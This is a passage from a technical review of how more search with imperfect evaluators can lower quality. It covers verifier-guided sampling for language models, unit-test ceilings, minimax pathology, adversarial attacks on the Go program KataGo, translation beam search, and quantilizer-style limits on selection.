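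### Lost solve rate and overoptimisation

These results differ from the ones that Cobbe and Snell and their colleagues reported. The solve rate ignores the final choice, because one correct solution among 32 is enough even if the system would have returned one of the other 31. Accuracy depends on both stages:

accuracy = solve rate × chance of choosing a correct solution when there is one.

Suppose the base policy solves a problem 5% of the time. With 32 independent samples, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. If the system picks one of those samples at random, it is right 5% of the time, the same as without search. Repeated sampling can therefore generate a correct answer much more often than beam search and still give the user worse answers.

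Snell and colleagues found that beam search gave more accurate final answers than best-of-n on moderately hard problems, whereas Yu and colleagues found that it solved fewer hard problems. These findings may both be true because a beam search that discards many correct solutions can still leave a larger share of correct ones among those that remain, which makes the final choice easier. The studies also used different models and verifiers. For a user who can check results exactly, such as with a proof checker, the solve rate is what matters, and independent sampling looks better.

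In the main comparison, the solve rate of beam search rose with the number of solutions, but more slowly than that of repeated sampling. Such a system gets less than it could from its budget, but it still finds more right answers as the budget grows, so there is no reason to say that it is aiming at anything else. When accuracy falls, as it did for Cobbe and colleagues beyond 400 samples, the extra search produces wrong answers to problems that a smaller search got right.

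One of Yu and colleagues' experiments comes closer to overoptimisation. They kept 8 solutions at each step but raised the number of candidates, so the verifier selected a smaller fraction. This stronger selection with the same verifier did not improve the solve rate, and in some cases lowered it.

### How wide a beam should be

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate the point at which a wider beam stops helping. In their beam search, the model writes k continuations of each of k partial solutions, giving a pool of n = k² candidates at each step.

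They assume that exactly one candidate in the pool is correct. Its average score is higher than that of the n − 1 wrong ones by a gap Δ, and every score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The correct candidate gets one chance at a lucky error, while the wrong ones get n − 1 chances between them. By the extreme-value formula for the maximum of many normal draws, the luckiest wrong candidate scores about σ·√(2·log(n − 1)) above the average for wrong candidates. This is the optimizer's curse applied to one side only. Dalal and colleagues expect search to help as long as the gap is larger than this bonus:

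Δ > σ·√(2·log(n − 1)).

Solving for n gives the largest useful pool, and its square root, rounded down, gives the widest useful beam:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²), k̂ = ⌊√n̂⌋.

| Gap divided by noise (Δ/σ) | Largest useful pool | Widest useful beam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |
| 4 | about 3,000 | 54 |

According to the formula, a small improvement in the evaluator allows a much wider search, so improving the evaluator is a better use of effort than widening the beam.

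Dalal and colleagues point out that the formula is conservative, and they treat k̂ as a lower bound on the safe beam width. Beam search keeps k candidates, so it loses the correct one only if at least k wrong ones score higher, and real pools often contain several correct candidates. The approximation also overestimates the largest upward scoring error in small pools. The highest of 15 normal draws averages 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, not the 2.33 that the approximation gives, so a beam of width 4 would need a smaller gap than the table suggests.

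Search is still very useful at n̂, where the highest-scoring wrong candidate catches up with the correct one on average, so n̂ is not the point where search begins to do harm. With Δ = 2σ and a pool of 8, the correct candidate has the highest score 71% of the time, whereas a random pick would find it 12.5% of the time. With a pool of 100, far beyond n̂, the figures are 32% and 1%. Choosing by score always beats choosing at random in this model, because the correct candidate is more likely than any other to have the highest score.

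In the model, the chance of success falls as the search grows because the pool never contains more than one correct candidate, so correct candidates become rarer. If correct candidates instead make up a fixed share of what the base policy writes, the results of Yano and colleagues apply, and accuracy rises towards 100% because the scores of correct and incorrect candidates are equally spread. Their formula for a turning point has the same form as the one for n̂, but it divides the gap by the difference between the two spreads rather than by the noise.

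Dalal and colleagues tested their prediction on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects including mathematics, medicine and logic. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and beam widths of 1 to 4. They scored candidate text either by the model's own confidence in it (perplexity scoring) or with a process verifier trained on Math-Shepherd. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over subjects.

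| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Verifier, width 1 | Verifier, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Search helped all three models when guided by the verifier, but none when guided by perplexity. This supports the idea that models can benefit more from additional search when the evaluator is better. It is weaker evidence that search with a poor evaluator does harm, because the drops for Llama and Mistral with perplexity are about 1.5 and 1.2 standard errors, if the errors at the two widths are independent.

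The experiment does not test the formula itself, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ. They also did not find a turning point for the verifier, since all three models did best at the widest beam tested. At that width, one run on one subject took about a week on a single A100 graphics processor, which made wider beams impractical.

They also looked at 25 biology questions that the model with perplexity scoring got right at width 1 and wrong at width 4. The wrong solutions scored higher, which they call reward inversion. But beam search selects for high scores, so its solutions would usually score higher whether they were right or wrong. Their data on near-ties is more informative. In 44% of 2,770 selections, the top two candidates' scores differed by less than 0.1, and in one case the search rejected the correct path over a difference of 0.009. A developer can measure these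 margins without knowing any answers, though a small margin does no harm when both candidates are correct.

### What a stronger verifier changes

Developers will have to find the turning point unless better verifiers eliminate it, in which case they could search as much as their compute budget allows. In experiments so far, better verifiers have moved it, often beyond the largest budget tested. Snell and colleagues saw a decline with their outcome verifier and a growing lead for their process verifier. Gui and colleagues, using newer reward models that saw the question, found no clear decline in up to 256 samples. Yu and colleagues did not test larger verifiers but thought they might reduce the losses. A decline could still begin at a larger budget, so these results don't show that the turning point has disappeared.

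Even when more samples always help, a learned verifier can be much less useful than an exact check. Suppose the base policy is right 10% of the time. With an exact check, the system fails only if every sample is wrong, and 44 samples bring the chance of failure below 1%. Now suppose a learned verifier's scores for correct and wrong solutions are normally distributed with the same spread, and correct solutions average two standard deviations higher. This verifier ranks a correct solution above a wrong one 92% of the time, and more samples always help. But with 44 samples the system still fails 18% of the time, and it needs about 1,000 to bring the failure rate down to 1%. Yano and colleagues prove more generally that with an exact check, failures shrink exponentially as the number of samples grows, while with a learned verifier they shrink far more slowly.

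*Give Up to Get More* (2026) found a similar difference in practice. It tested a method for deciding how much computing power to use on each problem. On MATH-500, a strong process reward model preserved about half of the method's gain, and a weaker one preserved only a small part. The positive results apply mainly to tasks with answer keys, unit tests or proof checkers.

### Proof checkers and unit tests

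A proof checker is a program that verifies each line of a proof written in a formal language. If it accepts a proof, the proof is valid, no matter how many attempts came before. It may fail to accept some valid proofs, for instance because it runs out of time, but the system can keep trying. As long as the formal statement matches the intended theorem, search has no errors to exploit, and the solve rate equals the accuracy.

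Unit tests run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They fall between a proof checker and a learned verifier because they involve no learned model, but a wrong program can pass if the tests miss the cases where it fails. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies systems that write programs until one passes.

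Such a system accepts or rejects each program and never ranks those that pass. Say that each attempt has probability c of being correct and passing, and probability f of being wrong and passing. The chance that the system returns a correct program within n attempts is

c/(c + f) · (1 − (1 − c − f)ⁿ).

The chance of returning a correct program rises with the number of attempts, n, towards a ceiling of c/(c + f), where c is the chance that an attempt is correct and f is the chance that it is wrong but passes the test. If the two are equally likely, the ceiling is 50% at any budget. With a pass-or-fail test, a program returned after 1,000 attempts is no more likely to be wrong than one that passed on the first attempt at the same problem. Best-of-n with a learned verifier is different because a larger search pushes further into the highest scores, where errors may be concentrated.

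Stroebl and colleagues measured these ceilings on two sets of simple programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests to accept programs and extended versions, with many additional tests, as the true score. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong, and the relationship between model strength and error rate was nearly linear across several model families. Some of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. A subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. If the researchers had also used the original tests to measure success, they would not have seen the difference, just as a rising proxy score does not reveal overoptimisation.

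They also examined what happens if a wrong program does damage. They gave a correct program a value of 1, a wrong program that passed the check a value between 0 and -8, and returning no program a value of 0. When wrong programs had a negative value, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and for some weak models it was zero. As the number of attempts grew, the value of the search rose and then fell, even though computing power was treated as free.

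This has a different cause from overoptimisation, although it looks similar. On any single task, the expected value rises with every attempt if c is larger than f times the penalty for a wrong program, and falls with every attempt if c is smaller. A peak appears only when the two kinds of task are mixed. Suppose that half of the tasks are easy, with c = 50% and f = 0, half are hard, with c = 1% and f = 5%, and the penalty is 1. The average value per task is 0.23 after one attempt, peaks at 0.40 after four or five, and falls to 0.17 after 200. The easy tasks are finished early, and after that most programs that pass are wrong answers to hard tasks. The share of tasks with a correct program never falls. There would be no peak if the system could recognise the hard tasks and give up on them.

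Stronger models don't necessarily make the tests more reliable. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, which seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues. The two findings appear to concern different ratios. Suppose a weak model and a strong model each write 100 programs. The weak model gets 80 wrong, and 8 of those pass. The strong model gets 10 wrong, and 3 of those pass. The strong model's wrong programs pass more often, at 30% compared with 10%. But if all the correct programs pass too, 3% of the strong model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 29% of the weak model's.

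Adding more checks helps only if they miss different errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also found that adding language-model judges can make a system more likely to accept a wrong answer when the judges miss the same errors. A stricter test can help more than a larger search. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), a strict test on programs led to better results than a looser one with four times as many samples, but the model was trained on the accepted programs, so its weights changed.

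## Deeper search in board games and machine translation

The rules of chess and Go determine who has won a finished game, much as a proof checker determines whether a proof is valid. But a program choosing a move early in the game can rarely search to the end, so it stops after some number of moves and uses an evaluator to estimate who is winning. Since about 1980, researchers have studied what happens when such a program searches deeper with the same evaluator. Translation researchers faced a similar problem in the 2010s, and their results were much less encouraging.

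### How deeper search can choose worse moves

Most early game programs used minimax search. The program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, applies its evaluator to the positions it reaches, and works backwards. When it is the program's turn, a position gets the highest value among the positions that can follow it. When it is the opponent's turn, it gets the lowest, because the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program.

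A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose every position has two legal moves and is either won or lost for the program with perfect play from then on. The program must choose between move A, which wins, and move B, which loses. Its evaluator labels each position as won or lost and is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position. If both moves get the same label, the program picks one at random. When it looks one move ahead, it chooses correctly 90% of the time.

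Now let it look two moves ahead. Since A wins, both of the opponent's replies to A lead to positions that are won for the program. The search rates A as won only if the evaluator labels both of them correctly, which has probability 0.9², or 81%. After B, suppose one reply keeps the opponent's win and the other throws it away. The search wrongly rates B as won if the evaluator mislabels the good reply and correctly labels the blunder, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. The chance of choosing A is then

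½ · (1 + 0.81 − 0.09) = 86%.

The table continues the calculation. In the middle column, a player with a winning position always has exactly one move that keeps the win. In the last column, no player can lose a winning position after the first move, so every position after A is won and every position after B is lost.

| Moves searched | Correct choice, one good move per turn | Correct choice, no later blunders possible |
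|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 86% | 90% |
| 3 | 83% | 97% |
| 4 | 77% | 96% |
| 5 | 73% | 99.7% |
| 6 | 67% | 99.5% |

In the middle column, the optimizer's curse applies at every level of the tree. Search favours positions that the evaluator has overrated when it takes the highest value, and underrated ones when it takes the lowest. In the last column, neighbouring positions have the same true value, so a single wrong label matters less because several others contradict it.

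Don Beal built a simple mathematical model of minimax in 1980 and was surprised to find that the backed-up values were somewhat less trustworthy than the evaluator's direct estimates, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki. In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) independently described an infinite class of game trees on which deeper search makes the choice of move increasingly random. Researchers call this minimax pathology.

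Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, proved a more general version. Suppose the evaluator has some minimum chance of giving any position its highest possible score, and this chance depends only to a limited extent on the scores of other positions at the same depth. If each position offers enough moves, deeper search makes it increasingly likely that all the available moves get that score, leaving the program to choose among them at random.

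Nau also tested two kinds of artificial game. In a P-game, a random process marks each square of a board as a win for one player or the other. The players take turns cutting the board into equal strips and keeping one, until one square is left, which decides the winner. The evaluator scores a position by the share of remaining squares that favour the player who moved to it. An N-game has the same moves, but its squares are marked so that neighbouring positions are similar in strength. The table shows how often minimax chose a winning move over a losing one with seven moves left and five options at each.

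| Moves searched | P-game | N-game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 or 7 | 100% | 100% |

In the P-game, guessing would be right half the time. A one-move search did slightly better than that, but a five-move search lost more than half of this advantage. A six-move search reached close enough to the end of the game for the evaluator to be exact, and every choice was correct.

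Nau replaced minimax with a rule that treats the evaluator's scores as probabilities of winning and combines them as if they were independent. The new rule avoided the decline and chose correctly more often in P-games, but in a tournament of 3,200 games it won only slightly more often than minimax.

### Why chess mostly escapes

Chess programs have generally played better the deeper they searched, so something about chess must prevent the decline. Nau argued that each move changes a chess position only a little, so the positions that can follow a given one are similar in strength. N-games also have this property, and none that he tested showed pathology.

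Another explanation is that chess games can end early. Nau reports that Judea Pearl studied one class of games and showed that avoiding pathology requires the evaluator's error to fall by more than half with each extra move of depth. When Pearl changed these games to let them end at random points, the pathology disappeared. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested a related idea by running one program with two evaluators. The first detected wins only at the bottom of the tree, and the second detected them at various levels. Deeper search led to worse play only with the first.

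Evaluators also tend to be more accurate later in a game, when less remains uncertain. In the example with moves A and B, a two-move search does better than a one-move search if the evaluator's error rate falls from 10% to below 7% on the later positions. This requirement is much weaker than Pearl's, so whether deeper search helps depends heavily on the structure of the game.

*Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) suggests that the problem lay partly in the early models. It uses evaluations that can take any real value instead of only "won" or "lost", and finds that modelling the evaluator's error appropriately is enough to remove the pathology. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) credits *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) with combining the competing explanations. Pathology is worst when each position offers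 many moves, nearby positions differ greatly in value, and the evaluator uses only a few distinct scores. It is rare in real games but occurs in certain parts of chess and in some versions of the board game kalah.

### The same effect in Monte Carlo tree search

Minimax remains common in chess programs, but strong Go programs mostly use Monte Carlo tree search, which averages the evaluations below a move instead of taking the highest and lowest. Nguyen and Ramanujan showed that averaging can introduce an error of its own, although it might be expected to cancel independent errors.

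They studied UCT, the most widely used form of the algorithm. At each position s on the way down the tree, UCT chooses the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · √( log n(s) / n(a) ),

where Q(a) is the average evaluation found below that move so far, n(s) and n(a) count how often the search has visited the position and the move, and c is a constant. A larger c makes the search spread its effort more evenly.

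Their artificial games have an adjustable "critical rate". When a player has a winning position, one move always keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a probability equal to the critical rate. At a rate of 1, only one move per turn keeps the win, as in the middle column of the first table above.

For games with a critical rate of 1, they proved that UCT can get worse with more search even if its evaluator is perfect. With two moves per position, as before, the share of won positions is 100% immediately after a winning move and 0% immediately after a losing one. The difference halves with each further level, because both sides of the tree increasingly contain positions reached through blunders that good players would avoid. Ten levels down, it is only 0.1 percentage points. A search that spreads its effort evenly and averages all its results can therefore distinguish the two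 moves when its tree is small but fail to do so as the tree grows.

The proof requires c to be at least √(N³ / (2 log N)) for a tree of N positions, which is about 8,500 for 1,000 positions. A won position counts as +1 and a lost one as −1, so with c that large, the estimates have almost no influence on where the search goes. Nobody would choose such a setting, so the experiments are more informative than the theorem.

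Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran UCT for between 10 and 100,000 iterations. Their evaluators drew scores at random from the distributions that Stockfish, a strong chess program, gives to won and lost positions. At a critical rate of 1, more search worsened decisions at every value of c they report, however many moves each position offered. At 0.9, the effect depended on the other settings, and at 0.5 it almost vanished. Minimax also got worse in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 or more.

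They then estimated critical rates in about 20,000 chess positions at each of several stages and found that 40% to 50% were above 0.9. Deeper search still improves play in chess. One possible reason is that critical rates in real games vary from position to position, whereas the artificial games keep the same rate for all 50 moves. The artificial evaluators also make independent errors on neighbouring positions, which is probably not true of real evaluators. The experiments show that pathology can affect Monte Carlo tree search, but Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether it does in practice.

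### AlphaZero and the gains from search

AlphaZero is a program that learns board games by playing against itself. It combines Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network that has two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each legal move, which guides the search towards promising moves. The value output estimates the chance of winning, so the program doesn't have to play each line to the end.

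The search also uses the exact rules of the game to determine which moves are legal, what the board looks like after each one, and whether the game is over. If further search along a line reaches the end of the game, it uses the true result instead of the value network's estimate and includes that result in the averages for every earlier position on the line.

During training, the policy output learns to imitate the search's move choices, and the value output learns to predict who wins the self-play games. Both then stay fixed during matches, whatever the search budget.

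Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the effect of that budget in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained networks of many sizes, then had fixed copies play with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. Another program, MoHex, plays perfectly on a 9×9 board, which gives an exact upper limit for the true score.

Larger trees made the same network substantially stronger. Its strength followed an S-shaped curve, leveling off at the top rather than turning down. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyzes the results, notes that training always used trees of 64 positions, so all the variation in strength comes from search during play. Jones also found that ten times as much training compute could replace about fifteen times as much search, until no search remained.

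A good evaluator can also make up for much less search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports chess matches between AlphaZero and Stockfish in which each had one minute per move. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, but AlphaZero lost none of the games. The two programs also searched differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the evaluator.

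Jones rated his programs with the Elo system, which predicts match results from the difference between two players' ratings. It assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. That isn't always true, so a program could have an excellent rating and still lose to a weak opponent that exploits a particular mistake.

### Attacks on KataGo

KataGo, an open-source Go program trained the same way as AlphaZero, had such a weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program to beat it. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

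The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by encouraging it to build a large ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo's value network wrongly treats the ring as safe. For most of the game, the network typically gives KataGo a more than 99% chance of winning, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

The table shows how often the attacker won as KataGo's search budget grew. A visit is one walk down the search tree, and the attacker used 600 visits per move throughout.

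| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so it could be off by more than ten percentage points, but it is clearly below 97%.

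More search helped KataGo even though its opponent had trained to exploit its evaluator. This is a case of adversarial Goodhart, in which the attacker finds the evaluator's errors, rather than overoptimisation, in which search itself finds them and the true score falls. Here search partly corrects the errors. When it follows a line as far as the capture, the stones are gone from the board and the value network can judge the position accurately. This takes a lot of compute, because the search has to find that line among a huge number of others, and the network's output doesn't indicate that the ring is in danger.

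An earlier, simpler attacker got KataGo to pass too early, then passed too and won on points under the rules in use. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but a rule that forbade premature passing stopped it completely. The rule corrected that one mistake but did not improve the network's judgment of rings of stones.

A person can also carry out the ring attack without a computer's help. A Go expert on the team learned it from game records and beat KataGo running with 100,000 visits. He even beat a top-ranked KataGo bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, though a human professional would almost never lose with that advantage.

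### What retraining achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. This changed the evaluator, and by May 2023 a new network using just 32 visits won all 50 games against the original attacker. A small amount of retraining helped far more against this attacker than running the old network with ten million visits.

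But Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won 17.5%, though over only 40 games. The attacker still used rings, in a slightly different way.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three stronger defences. The first was the developers' own retraining, which had continued and expanded. The second alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, so that the defender learned to beat a series of different attacks. The third was a new Go program trained from scratch with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional neural network like KataGo's. The researchers attacked each defended program with newly trained opponents.

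| Defended program | KataGo-style visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained on attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Retrained on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Retrained on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
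| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% and 65% figures come from different attackers. The one that won 91% used an entirely new trick that led KataGo to repeatedly give away two stones and break a rule against repeating positions. All the others in the table used rings. People find the ring attacks almost equally easy to defend against, but a network that had learned to stop one version often failed against the next.

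Each attacker won less often as the defender searched more, but by very different amounts. Eight times as much search nearly eliminated the separate attacker's wins in the nine-round experiment. The last attacker in the series still won 42% of games when the defender used sixteen times more search than that. A developer who had tested only the separate attacker might have concluded that a few thousand visits were enough.

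Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and they suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the vulnerability. The network design is probably not the cause, since the vision transformer also failed. They suspect self-play training instead, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

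### Wider beams in translation

A neural translation system writes a sentence token by token, as a language model does, and generally uses beam search to look for the translation with the highest probability. The same model is therefore both the base policy and the evaluator, and the proxy score is the log probability it assigns to the text.

In older statistical translation systems, a wider beam usually improved both the model's score and translation quality. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that this no longer held for neural systems. They tested eight language pairs using BLEU, an automatic measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. In almost all cases, quality peaked at some beam width and then fell as the beam widened further. The best width ranged from 4 (Czech to English) to about 30 (English to Romanian).

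Wider beams lowered quality mainly by producing shorter translations. Each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so shorter translations tend to score higher. A common correction is to divide the log probability by the translation's length. This raised peak quality in five of the eight language pairs and moved the best width to between 30 and 50 in most of them, but quality still fell at larger widths. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) gave the problem its usual name and notes that many researchers had seen quality fall with beams wider than 5 or 10.

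Copying the source sentence is another high-scoring mistake. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found that wider beams made it more often. On an English-to-French test, copies made up 2.6% of outputs with a beam of 1 and 3.5% with a beam of 20. Training collections contain some sentence pairs in which the translation is a copy of the source. The model gives a low probability to starting a copy, but a very high one to each copied word after that. A narrow beam discards the unlikely first word, while a wide one keeps it long enough for the copy to reach a high total score.

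### When exact search returns nothing

Beam search explores only a tiny part of the possible translations. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduced a way to search all of them. A partial translation can only become less probable as it grows, so the search can safely drop it once it is less probable than the best complete translation found so far. This rules out enough possibilities to make exact search feasible, though too slow for everyday use.

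They ran it with a standard Transformer model on 2,169 sentences from an English-to-German test. In the table, a search error means the method did not find the model's highest-scoring translation.

| Search method | BLEU | Sentences with a search error | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

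For 51.8% of the sentences, the model gave its highest probability to an empty translation. Beam search with a beam of 100 avoided most of this failure because it still missed the highest-scoring translation for 53.6% of sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that translation of this kind needs "just the right amount of beam search errors".

An empty output can be more probable than any good translation. Suppose a good translation has 40 tokens and the model assigns each one a probability of 80%. The probability of the whole translation is 0.8⁴⁰, or about 1 in 7,500. If the model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to ending the sentence immediately, the empty translation is more than seven times as probable. Sampling from the model would produce it only about once in a thousand attempts, because many good translations share most of the remaining probability. Exact search always finds it, but a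 beam of 10 would usually drop it at the first step, since at least ten first words are normally more likely than ending the sentence.

The same calculation suggests that the problem should be worst for long sentences, and the empty translation was the highest-scoring output for almost all sentences with more than 40 tokens. The problem was less common with better models. With a larger, highly tuned Transformer, the empty translation scored highest for 25.8% of sentences, about half the share for the standard one. The shares for two other network designs were 41.2% and 47.7%.

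Stahlberg and Byrne also tried to correct the model's score. Requiring a translation to be at least a quarter as long as the source removed the empty outputs, but many translations were then only 30% to 50% as long as the source. Dividing the score by the translation's length worked much better. They could run this comparison on roughly half of the test sentences, where exact search scored 36.4 with the correction and 27.2 without it. Ordinary beam search of width 10 scored 37.0, so searching the entire space still didn't help.

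When they restricted exact search to translations of the same length as the human one, it scored 37.9 on those sentences, slightly above beam search. The model's probabilities therefore seem reasonably good at ranking translations of the same length. They rank translations badly when search can also choose the length, though a moderate beam limits this problem in practice.

### Search that can correct its evaluator

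In Go, looking further ahead can reveal that a group of stones is lost, even if the value network rated it safe. In translation, looking further ahead only produces more probabilities from the same model. Completing a sentence does not reveal whether it is a good translation, so a search that ranks translations by the model's probability cannot detect that the empty translation is bad. When Stahlberg and Byrne removed every search error, the model's own errors remained.

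Exact rules do not guarantee that deeper search improves play. Minimax applies the rules of a P-game perfectly, yet searching deeper makes it choose worse moves until the search gets close to the end of the game. KataGo can simulate every legal move and still lose most of its games to the ring attack, even when it searches with ten million visits. Deeper search helps only if it reaches a real outcome, or at least positions that the evaluator scores more accurately, before errors along the way outweigh the gain.

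Games and translation also differ in more than access to outcomes. A value network learns to predict who wins, whereas a translation model learns to predict the next token and is used as an evaluator only for convenience. Comparisons within games are better evidence. In Nau's P-games, with the same evaluator and search method, accuracy jumped from 53.8% to 100% when the search came within a move of the end. Abramson's program played worse with deeper search only when its evaluator could not recognise wins before the bottom of the tree.

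A language model that searches with a learned verifier is closer to the translation system than to the board game programs, even if the verifier scores every step, because the finished solution also gets only a learned score. Running code or checking a formal proof gives the search a result that does not come from the evaluator, as the end of a game does. Many uses of language models have no such check before the answer reaches the user, and more search does not add one.

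## Tests of methods that limit the search

Developers who have no exact check can still limit how strongly a search selects. Doing so also tests the explanation for overoptimisation. If the true score falls because the evaluator makes its worst errors on rare, high-scoring outputs, then a search that seldom returns such outputs should avoid the fall, even with the same evaluator and base policy.

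### Quantilizers

*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the problem using an agent that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute, proposed replacing such maximisers with quantilizers. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's outputs by proxy score and samples one from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probabilities under the base policy.

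An output y in the top fraction therefore has probability π₀(y)/q, and every other output has probability zero. If h(y) is the harm that y does, and harm is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ h(y)·π₀(y)/q ≤ (1/q) · (expected harm of the base policy),

where the sum runs over the top fraction only.

Suppose one answer in 100,000 from the base policy does $1 million of damage and the rest do none, so the average damage is $10 per answer. A quantilizer with q = 1% does at most $1,000 of damage per answer on average, because it returns the harmful answer at most once in 1,000 times. If the evaluator gives that answer its highest score, best-of-n with a million samples returns it almost every time.

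The bound holds for any evaluator and any kind of harm, so using it doesn't require knowing which outputs the evaluator misjudges. It requires a base policy that is rarely harmful. The factor also multiplies over a series of choices. A system that picks each of ten steps from the top half of its options can make a complete output 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely as it is under the base policy.

Best-of-n has a similar limit, since it makes no output more than n times as likely as the base policy does, but its answers rank lower on average for the same limit. With a limit of ten, a quantilizer's answer outranks 95% of the base policy's outputs on average, and best-of-n's outranks 91%. Each extra sample also raises the limit for best-of-n, while a quantilizer's stays at 1/q. Sriraman and Block's variant, which picks at random from the top 1/M of n samples, is a quantilizer built from samples. In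 the example with three kinds of answer, picking from the top tenth returns a flawed answer 1% of the time, which is ten times the base policy's rate and the most the bound allows.

### Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n, which Halder and Pehlevan analysed, picks one of n samples at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ · proxy score). λ is the inverse of their temperature T, so a higher λ favours samples with high proxy scores more strongly, and λ = 0 gives the base policy.

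Plain best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, but soft best-of-n also depends on the distances between them. In the example with three kinds of answer, the proxy scores are 0, 1 and 2. With a very large n, the best λ is about 2.8, which gives an expected true score of only 0.49. A λ high enough to suppress the many ordinary answers also favours flawed answers over good ones by the same factor. If the search replaces each score with its rank between 0 and 1, the best λ is about 39 and the expected true score is 0.90, close to the 0.91 that best-of-n reaches at its turning point.

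Khalaf and colleagues introduced Best-of-Poisson to avoid having to set both n and λ. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. Averaging the best-of-n densities over the Poisson distribution gives the density of the winner's rank u:

(μu + 1) · e^(μ(u − 1)).

Best-of-Poisson's output distribution is very close to the one that achieves the highest average rank for a given KL divergence from the base policy. At equal average rank, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher. The ideal distribution weights every possible output by e^(λu), where u is the output's rank, and computing it for a language model would mean summing over every possible continuation of the text.

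Best-of-Poisson can protect the true score only through the choice of μ, because getting a high proxy score for little KL divergence is not enough by itself. In the three-answer example, its true score peaks at 0.90 with an average of 39 samples and falls to −0.26 with an average of 1,000, as best-of-n's does.

### Finding the setting with HedgeTune

HedgeTune is Khalaf and colleagues' method for making that choice. It needs a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to ranks and calculates how the average true score would change if the search selected slightly more strongly. It then looks for the setting at which this change is zero. For best-of-n, the condition is

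∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0,

where Q(u) is again the average true score at rank u. In the three-answer example the solution is n = 37.7, which rounds to the turning point of 38. For soft best-of-n, the condition is that true score and rank have zero covariance among the outputs that the search returns. If higher-ranked outputs are still better on average within that group, a higher λ will help.

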